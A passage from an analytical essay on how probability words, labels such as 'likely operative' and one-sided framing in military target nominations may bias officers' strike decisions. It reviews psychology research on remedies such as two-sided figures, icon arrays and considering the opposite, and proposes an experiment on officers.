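All of these readers were members of the public, but some evidence suggests that professionals learn the scale imperfectly. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, leave out some of the official ones and may use others in unofficial senses. Wintle and colleagues also cite research on small groups of Canadian and British analysts who understood the terms differently from their organisations' lists. Even weather forecasters, who train with fixed definitions, interpret the terms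 differently when the context changes. If the same happens in targeting, readers could take "likely" to mean one probability beside "bomb-maker" and another beside "courier".

A contributor to The Cipher Brief complains that the seven-point scale is restrictive and cumbersome and that analysts seldom consult it. The contributor has sat through debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and doubts that the reader cared. The distinction could matter a great deal in a target nomination, because up to 45 in 100 men described as "likely" operatives would not be operatives, compared with at most 20 in 100 of those described as "very likely" operatives.

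The directive also covers intelligence agencies' analytic products, which may not include a nomination that a combat headquarters drafts under time pressure. An officer who reads "likely" in a nomination cannot assume that its author was using any scale.

### Phrases that point towards an action

Words for probability differ in how likely they make something sound and in whether they draw attention to reasons for or against it. The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this second difference directionality. "Some chance he is a fighter" leads a reader to think of reasons why he might be one, such as a phone call, while "not certain he is a fighter" leads the reader to think of reasons why he might not be, such as the lack of a weapon. An analyst could use either phrase for a man with a 40% chance of being a fighter, but the first gives more encouragement to strike.

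In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, people read either that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working or that its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility". This effect is much larger than most effects in research on gain and loss framing, but it applies to strikes only by analogy because the participants were choosing a medical treatment.

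Directionality explains why the official terms work against the civilian in the invented record, favouring the strike even when they are accurate. On the American, British and NATO scales, every term for a probability between 10% and 35% contains "unlikely" or "improbable", which draw attention to the event *not* happening. An American analyst who follows the directive therefore has no standard way to say that a 30% chance deserves attention. The same analyst may describe the man as a "likely operative", which draws attention to his guilt.

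Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. An analyst who uses words can therefore recommend an action unintentionally, which is hard to reconcile with another rule in the directive that forbids analysts to shape their assessments to advocate a policy. If a commander is supposed to make the decision, this is a strong argument for giving the commander the number.

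### Numbers and support for risky action

Officials have long resisted expressing probabilities as percentages because they fear that this makes a guess look scientific. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps maintain the US target database, told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. If the fear is justified, officers would be more willing to strike when a nomination reads "70%" than when it reads "likely".

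Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested three versions of this fear in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 workers on Mechanical Turk. Numbers might raise support for a proposed action in general. They might strengthen whatever case an analyst was making, so that a high chance of collateral damage would count more heavily against a drone strike. Or they might make people less willing to gather more information before acting.

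Instead, participants who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. These experiments are some of the best evidence available on how the wording of a nomination might affect professionals, because they varied how analysts expressed uncertainty and measured support for acting on it. However, the professionals were survey volunteers and were not deciding on real operations.

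It is unclear why numbers made people more cautious. Wintle's participants read "likely" as 73% on average, barely above the 70% it replaces, so a higher reading of the word probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps readers who see "70%" work out the other 30%, but take "likely" as a conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation on target nominations.

Using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially participants with the poorest judgment. An army could therefore benefit from showing commanders numerical probabilities and still need to train the analysts who supply them.

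The need for training looks considerable. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials, nearly three-quarters of them serving military officers, at four colleges in North America and Europe. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, putting too much faith in claims that turned out to be untrue. Their biases were similar whether they answered in words or in numbers, which suggests that banning percentages would not make them less overconfident.

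These were quick, intuitive answers to survey questions, and an analyst who spends a week on one man may do better. One study of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian government analysts found that they were underconfident. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the overconfidence of Friedman's officials. But if an intelligence cell's "90%" judgments were right only as often as those officials' were, 42 of every 100 men it called "very likely" operatives would not be operatives.

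### The case for words

Many analysts still prefer words to numbers, and habit is only part of the reason. The British guidance argues that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so "55%" would imply a precision that nobody has. A US estimate in 2007 warned that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Kent disparagingly called the colleagues who resisted his scale "poets", but he conceded that many readers are poets too and that, when an analyst chooses a term carefully, they will miss its exact meaning.

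An analyst can avoid false precision without giving up numbers by writing "60–80%" instead of "70%". Precision may also be more useful than its critics assume. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to coarser categories like the official ones and found that the forecasts became less accurate. Numbers are easier to check afterwards, too. Mandel and Irwin mention an old suspicion that forecasters like words partly because a forecast made in words can't be proved wrong.

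A better objection is that a single probability leaves out how strong the evidence behind it is. Suppose one model has flagged 10 men like the one in the record, of whom 7 proved to be operatives, and another has flagged 1,000, of whom 700 did. Both support a figure of 70%, but the margin of error is about 28 points for the first and 3 for the second. A few more cases could change the first figure substantially.

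Intelligence agencies use confidence levels to express this second kind of doubt. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex or changeable the subject is. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers easily confuse them. An officer who reads "We have high confidence that he is likely an operative" could become nearly certain that he is one, although the sentence means only that the analyst has good grounds for a probability between 55% and 80%.

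Confidence levels can fail in the same way as words for probability. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, written before the invasion, among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The database entry for the school at Minab kept a high confidence level for years after the building had changed. Under Directive 203, analysts should describe the age of their information and whether it still holds. In the Minab entry, those details would have been more useful than another word for confidence.

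Canadian experience suggests that analysts can get used to expressing probability in numbers. Between 2004 and 2011, Alan Barnes had his intelligence unit add figures to its judgments, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". His staff objected at first that the figures looked like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, the analysts came to accept the figures and paid more attention to what they were estimating.

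### Turning a model's score into a word

The argument about false precision changes with software, because software starts with a number. A classifier's output of 0.70 is calculated, but it is not necessarily a probability. Most classifiers produce a raw score of any value and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The developers may have tuned the model only to rank fighters above civilians, which it can do well even if every score is too high.

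To find out what a score of 0.70 means, an army has to take men with scores near 0.70, establish who they really were and count the results. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this, with investigators checking 100 men at each of three scores. Its terms come from Directive 203.

| Model's score | Term for that score | Operatives among 100 men checked | Term for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
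| 0.70 | Likely | 60 | Likely |
| 0.90 | Very likely | 75 | Likely |
| 0.97 | Almost certain | 85 | Very likely |

This model is overconfident, and the words make this harder to see. In the top row, 40% of the men are not operatives, instead of 30%, but the screen would still show "likely".

Developers can often correct such scores with a method called temperature scaling. They turn each score into odds, take the logarithm, divide by a number T and convert the result back:

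log(corrected odds) = log(raw odds) / T

They choose the value of T that best fits the cases they have checked, in this example T = 2. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking their square root, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. The order of the men on the list stays the same.

The correction depends on accurate checks. If investigators rely on strike records that count unidentified dead men as enemies by default, an overconfident model will look well calibrated or even too cautious. A model can also be right on average and wrong about particular groups. Suppose half of the men who score 0.70 live in a city, where 85% of them are operatives, and the other half live in villages, where 55% are. The score is correct overall, but it understates the risk of misidentifying villagers.

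Even a calibrated score is only the probability that a man belongs to the model's class, which may include people who are not lawful targets. Suppose the score is 0.70, 80% of the class are fighters, and there is a 95% chance that the man at the building owns the phone that the model scored. If these chances are independent, and nobody outside the class is a lawful target, the probability that he is a lawful target is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 53%. The same evidence that labels him a "likely operative" therefore gives a roughly even chance that he may lawfully be attacked.

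### When software writes and reads the words

Language models now draft some of these summaries, and they also have to choose words for probability. Catarina Belém and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the ten models they tested matched such words to numbers much as people do. But the models' answers also depended on whether the statement the word described was true. A model that ranks targets might therefore assign "likely" a different value depending on what its training data contained about the subject, when it should report only what the analyst expressed. The models in that study are now old, and the test did not involve targeting.

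Official guidance has been slow to deal with this, and the British guidance of March 2025 does not mention AI. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British study of senior decision-makers, recommends standard terminology for the uncertainty in intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they were more willing to trust such intelligence when a non-AI source they could interpret supported it.

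Errors can also build up when one program turns a score into a word and another turns the word back into a score. Suppose a classifier gives a man a calibrated score of 0.56, a drafting model writes "likely", and a ranking model converts that to 73%, which is how Wintle's participants interpreted the word on average. The man's score has risen 17 percentage points, and he may rank above someone whose file still has a score of 0.70. An army could prevent this by keeping the original score in the file at every step.

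## Whether two-sided or neutral wording removes the effect

To avoid one-sided nominations, an army could display both probabilities for each man in its system, such as "70% operative, 30% civilian", so that officers don't have to work out the ­second figure themselves. Psychologists have tested versions of this dual presentation in medicine and policing. They have also tested fuller descriptions, exercises in arguing the other side, and warnings. Each remedy has helped in at least one experiment, but none of those experiments involved decisions about whether to kill someone.

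### Both halves of the number

A reader who sees only "likely operative" may never consider the other possibility, and doctors judge differently when they see only part of the figures. In *Doctors and Patients’ Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recent hospital patients in Geneva judged an invented trial of a new drug. One group read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. Another read that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old one, and another that the new drug cut deaths by a third. A fourth group read all three descriptions.

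I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that the wording swayed doctors as easily as patients. Compared with people who read everything, the odds of seeing a benefit in the new drug were 0.45 times as high among those who read only about survival, 0.89 times as high among those who read only about deaths, and 4.40 times as high among those who read only about the one-third reduction. If 70% of the people who read everything had seen a benefit, these odds ratios would correspond to about 51%, 67% and 91% in the other three groups.

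The trial can't support the same summary's conclusion that the full description leads to the most accurate decisions. The researchers used the fully informed group as their standard of good judgment and had no separate way to tell who was right.

*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people who see both sides end up halfway between groups who see only one. The participants were first-year medical students in China, 404 of whom gave valid answers. They compared two cancer treatments. Out of 100 patients who had surgery, 50 died during the operation and 40 were alive after five years. Out of 100 who had radiotherapy, none died during treatment, but only 20 were alive after five years. The students rated their preference from 1 (certain of radiotherapy) to 6 (certain of surgery).

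| What the students read | Average when advising a patient | Average when choosing for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 3.41 | 2.64 |
| Survivors and deaths | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| Deaths only | 2.16 | 2.28 |

Students who read both descriptions answered more like those who had read only about survivors. This may be because the combined version mentioned survivors first and also ended its account of surgery with them. The wording had a significant effect only on students who were advising somebody else, whose position is a little closer to an officer's. However, Peng and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the effect differed significantly between these students and those choosing for themselves.

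Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, saw something similar when they showed graphs to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. People who saw both survival and mortality curves understood the information better than people who saw only mortality curves. People who saw both curves or only survival curves were also more willing to choose preventive surgery than those who saw only mortality curves. In Geneva, by contrast, readers of the full description answered most like readers who saw only the death rates. Showing both sides therefore doesn't reliably produce a middle position, and an army could not assume it would make officers more cautious.

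*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much of the effect remains. DeKay gave 1,697 US adults versions of the 600-lives problem about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the usual one-sided descriptions of the sure option, while others read complete ones, for example that 200 are saved and 400 are not, or that 200 do not die and 400 do.

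| Description of the sure option | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half only | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both halves | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the gap. Earlier researchers had usually found that doing so removed the whole gap, but many of them had tested fewer than 100 people.

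DeKay's explanation for the remaining 10 points is relevant to how an army should write a nomination. He scores a description +1 if it mentions only the good half, −1 if it mentions only the bad half, and 0 if it mentions both. On that basis two complete options should tie. But the complete gain version still says "saved" and "not saved", and he suspects that "400 people are not saved" sounds milder than "no people are saved", the phrase in the gamble. He therefore adjusts the score V of the sure option with a factor f:

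gain wording: fV + (1 − f)

loss wording: fV − (1 − f)

His data give f = 0.61. A complete sure option (V = 0) then scores +0.39 in the gain wording and −0.39 in the loss wording, against 0 for the gamble. The model predicts a remaining effect 0.39 times the usual size, and the observed ratio was 9.9/23.7, or 0.42. DeKay did not preregister this version of the model, but with the same f it also did better than most rival models on his two older samples.

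If he is right, a description can be complete and still lean to one side. "70% operative, 30% not an operative" contains the same figures as "30% civilian, 70% not a civilian", yet only one of the two classes gets a name in each. A two-sided version of the invented record should name both:

> There is a 70% chance that this adult man is an operative and a 30% chance that he is a civilian. A strike would remove the threat he poses if he is an operative and would put two bystanders at risk in either case.

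The officer learns about the two bystanders and the chance that the man is a civilian, both of which the threat wording left out. This wording is 30 words longer than "military-age male, likely operative; strike removes threat". At a reading speed of four words a second, that adds seven to eight seconds per file, or about 12 minutes for 100 files.

### Circles for senior police officers

A picture can show both the hits and the misses without putting either first. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, tried this with 60 senior British police officers, who averaged 16 years' service. The officers decided whether to recommend to the Home Office an invented technique for predicting which known terror suspects posed an imminent danger. They read either that it had correctly identified 91 in 100 suspects who went on to organise and commit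 an attack, or that it had missed 9 in 100. A week later they read the other version and decided again.

Half of the officers received the figures as numbers, and only 43% of them made the same recommendation both times. The other half saw an icon array, a block of 100 circles with one colour for the suspects identified and another for those missed, and 90% of them were consistent. The officers who saw the icon array also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those who saw numbers.

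This experiment is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the participants were experienced professionals judging the reliability of a method for identifying dangerous people. But it measured consistency, not accuracy. Neither version told officers how many harmless suspects the technique would flag, so an officer could confidently recommend it twice without knowing the fact that mattered most to those suspects. A clear visual display of an incomplete statistic might make that more likely. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, with about 30 officers in each half. In earlier medical research by Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic, bars and pie charts removed almost all of the framing effect, and icon arrays removed less.

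A small pilot with 64 students suggests why the circles might work better than two sentences. Some students received both versions as numbers, one after the other. Those who read the positive version first rated the technique's accuracy at 3.40 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.01 for those who read the negative version first. The order made no detectable difference among students who saw circles. The pilot's details are uncertain because the standard errors printed for the two averages (0.12 and 0.71) are too large for the significance level that Garcia-Retamero and Dhami report, and one of them is probably a misprint.

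If order matters this much, an army that always prints "70% operative" first keeps part of the original problem. Software could randomise the order of the two percentages so that the errors would not always favour a strike, but a man whose file happened to list "operative" first would still be worse off than one whose file listed it second. For the invented record, a block of 70 dark and 30 light circles would avoid the need to choose an order and would take a second or two to read, though the word "operative" in the key would keep whatever associations it has.

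### Observed facts in place of the category

Another remedy is to leave out the category and tell the officer what the sensors recorded. The officer then has to draw the conclusion and can see how little evidence supports it.

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) produced early evidence that a category name can change a choice on its own. They described the outcomes of surgery and radiotherapy to three groups, and in all three, surgery was more attractive when the researchers named the treatments than when they gave only the outcomes. The names did carry information, since people know things about surgery that a table of survival rates leaves out. An officer likewise has beliefs about "operatives", some true and some carried over from other cases.

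The closest test of fuller descriptions comes from *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care*, in which participants chose between intensive care and comfort care for premature babies, first after a brief description and then after a detailed one. Framing affected answers to only one of four questions, which used a brief description and figures with a large base. It had no detectable effect after the detailed description. But the same people answered both sets of questions, so they had already thought about the choice before they read the details. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, a detailed description weakened the effect of a euphemism but did not remove it.

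Under this remedy, the invented record might read:

> An adult man was seen at the building four times. He had one phone contact with a known fighter. He has no weapon on record, and his reason for visiting is unknown. Two bystanders are expected to be within reach of the strike.

The paragraph takes about eight seconds to read but much longer to judge, because the officer now has to make an assessment that the label had provided. Four visits mean little if 200 other people go to the building as often. Without that comparison, an officer may fall back on intuition, which could be worse than a well-tested score.

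Removing the score along with the label would discard information. A model may have combined hundreds of weak signals that no summary can list, and its score of 0.70 could be a better guide than the few facts that fit on a screen. An army could keep the number and define the class beside it, as in "0.70 for a class that includes fighters and paid civil employees". In the Israeli experiment, extra detail about the recommendation closed the gap between trust in people and trust in software, which suggests that military readers use such explanations.

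### Writing down why he may be a civilian

An officer who reads the facts on both sides can still look only for reasons to strike. *Have you considered the opposite?* describes this confirmation bias among criminal investigators. The remedy is to make people argue against their first impression before they decide.

In *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment*, Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) tested whether considering the opposite possibility reduces bias. They ran two experiments with 150 people in total, one about evidence on social issues and the other about judging personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as they could, probably because it gave them something definite to do. The researchers prompted it either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.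 The result with the materials is encouraging for software, since a nomination screen could display a competing explanation even when an officer has no time to think of one.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number shifted less. In a second study, the effects of the number and the arguments added together. Listing arguments would therefore lower an officer's estimate without cancelling the influence of a high score. An officer who first saw 0.90 would probably still give a higher estimate than one who first saw 0.70.

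The method has also worked against framing effects. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three invented medical decisions. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before they chose. The wording had no detectable effect on them, but it swayed the other students in two of the three decisions. With so few people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect. Listing both advantages and disadvantages is also more balanced than listing only the reasons why a man may be a civilian.

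That imbalance is defensible in targeting. The law already favours civilian status in cases of doubt, so writing the grounds for doubt on the form supports the officer's decision. For the invented record, the answer might be: "He may be visiting relatives. If so, women and children should be using the same door. Nobody has checked." This gives the officer something to look for in the video, which neither the two-sided numbers nor the list of facts would do.

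Requiring written reasons also takes more time than any other remedy. At five minutes a file, 50 files would take more than four hours. Officers short of time would be tempted to paste the same sentence into every file, and a form can easily allow this, as American target folders do with their stock phrase for collateral damage. An army could ask for reasons only where they are most likely to change the result, for example when the score is between 0.50 and 0.90. But that would exempt the high scores, where an overconfident model makes some of its worst mistakes.

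Software could write the reasons instead, as Palantir's feature for finding grounds to disqualify a target apparently does in some form. This would save the officer five minutes, but the officer might skim the result. The reasons would also add no independent evidence about the man if the same model wrote them from the same record.

### Warnings about wording

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. A line such as "Caution: the wording of this summary may affect your judgment" would take two or three seconds to read. McNeil and colleagues suggested in 1982 that doctors and patients who knew about framing might be less biased by it, but they had not shown this.

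Fei-Fei Cheng and Chin-Shan Wu tested in 2010 whether warnings reduce the framing effect. A strong warning reduced it more than a weak one, and the reader's personal involvement in the decision also mattered. Officers are involved in decisions about strikes, so a warning might work well on the first file but much less well on the five hundredth. At Minab, a senior officer reportedly had to approve every site with out-of-date intelligence, and the sites were still approved.

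An officer who learns that wording may have influenced her still has to guess in which direction and by how much. If threat wording raises her estimate of the danger from 60% to 70%, subtracting 5 points leaves her too ready to strike, while subtracting 25 may lead her to dismiss a real threat. After researchers told the Australian cadets that labels could be wrong, the cadets may have responded by ignoring correct labels as well.

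Experienced professionals still need help with framing effects. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, researchers gave intelligence agents, college students and older adults 30 choices worded in terms of gains and losses. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. A confident professional may well assume that a warning about framing applies to somebody else. However, these agents were choosing between gambles and sure options, not evaluating intelligence about a person.

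Telling officers how often the system is wrong may be more useful than a general caution. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-making framing in facial image comparison*, asked people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The framing of the possible answers made no difference, but people answered "same" more often when a larger share of the pairs matched. They suggest that telling staff how common mismatches are might prevent the worst errors. In the invented record, the equivalent line would be "Of every 100 men with this score, 30 are not operatives", which takes about as long to read as the caution and gives the officer information about the man.

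### Somebody still chooses the facts

None of these remedies produces a neutral nomination, because someone still has to decide which context to include. Suppose the man in the invented record made 300 phone calls in the month he spoke to the fighter. "One phone contact with a known fighter" and "one of his 300 calls was to a known fighter" are both accurate, but the second makes the contact look less important.

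This choice is also a form of information leakage. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research finding that listeners interpret such hints accurately. An officer who sees that an analyst chose to include the 300 calls may reasonably suspect that the analyst has doubts about the man.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that because no wording of a choice is neutral, somebody must decide how to frame it, and may as well do so in the chooser's interest. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gerd Gigerenzer disputes part of this reasoning. He denies that rational people must treat logically equivalent descriptions alike, so he does not take a framing effect as proof that choosers are unreliable and need guidance.

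The person who may die has no say in how a nomination is worded, and the officer's convenience is a poor guide to that person's interests. Thaler and Sunstein are still right that somebody has to choose the wording, but an army can limit the damage by choosing before it knows whom the wording will describe. It could set the same fields for every nomination (number of sightings, number of contacts out of all contacts, weapons seen, alternative explanations checked) and require "not known" where there is no answer. An analyst could then no longer leave out the 300 calls in one file and include them in another. People could still criticize the choice of fields, and they could do so before a strike.

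A longer form can also fail because the officer doesn't read all of it. An officer with 30 seconds may read only the first line of a two-sided, factual summary with reasons and a warning, and that line will usually be the category. Each added remedy leaves less time to read the others, so an army should know which ones work before it adds them all.

### An experiment on officers

None of the Israeli, West Point and Australian experiments tested whether the label "operative" has less influence when the officer also sees the chance that the man is a civilian.

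Researchers could test this by preparing six versions of one set of evidence, each with the same observations, score and two bystanders.

| | "Operative" | "Unidentified adult man" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat wording | "70% chance he is a fighter" | "70% chance he is a fighter" |
| Harm wording | "30% chance he is a civilian" | "30% chance he is a civilian" |
| Both | "70% fighter, 30% civilian" | "70% fighter, 30% civilian" |

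The participants should be officers who approve or recommend strikes, and a computer should randomly assign each officer to one version. The researchers would then compare approvals between the two columns to find the effect of the label, and between the rows to find the effect of the wording.

Suppose they want to detect a fall in approval from 50% to 40% between two groups. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

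n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (its power). The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and the 0.10 is the difference between 50% and 40%. Six groups of 385 make 2,310 officers, more than the 2,015 people in the Israeli experiment.

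To show that dual presentation *removes* the effect of a label, researchers would also have to compare the gap between the labels under one-sided wording with the gap under two-sided wording. If the gap fell from 10 points to zero, they would need about 770 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change. If it fell only to 5 points, they would need about 3,100. A smaller experiment could find no significant label effect under dual presentation because it had too few participants, and an army might wrongly announce that it had solved the problem.

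The study would need fewer officers if each one judged several files. Ten answers from one officer give less information than one answer from each of ten officers, because a cautious person tends to be cautious throughout. If the correlation between one officer's answers were 0.2, ten files would count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent answers. The researchers would then need about 108 officers in each group to detect the 10-point fall, and about 216 to detect its disappearance. Similarly, DeKay's 480 planned participants for the complete descriptions made four choices each, which gave him an 84% chance of detecting a small effect.

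Using several files would also let the researchers measure accuracy. They could build the files from closed cases in which investigators later established who the man was and what he did, and count him as a fighter only if he met the legal definition, whether or not he belonged to the model's class. Lawyers would first have to confirm that a strike on each real fighter would have been proportionate. The invented results below, for 70 fighters and 30 civilians, show why approval rates alone could mislead.

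| Wording and result | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat wording | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Both sides, officers more reluctant | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Both sides, officers better at telling them apart | 58 | 12 | 70 |

Approvals fall from 80 to 70 in both of the lower rows, so an army that recorded only approvals could not tell the two results apart. In the middle row, the officers have become equally reluctant about everyone, and they approve three fewer civilians and seven fewer fighters as targets. In the last row, they approve twelve fewer civilians and two more fighters.

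The choices would still be hypothetical, as in most of the framing research that Kühberger reviews. Officers might take more care if they had to defend each approval to a senior commander, as they might have to after a real strike. The researchers should also record whether each officer opened the video and how long the decision took. If dual presentation worked only because it led people to check the evidence, it would not help an officer who had no video to open.
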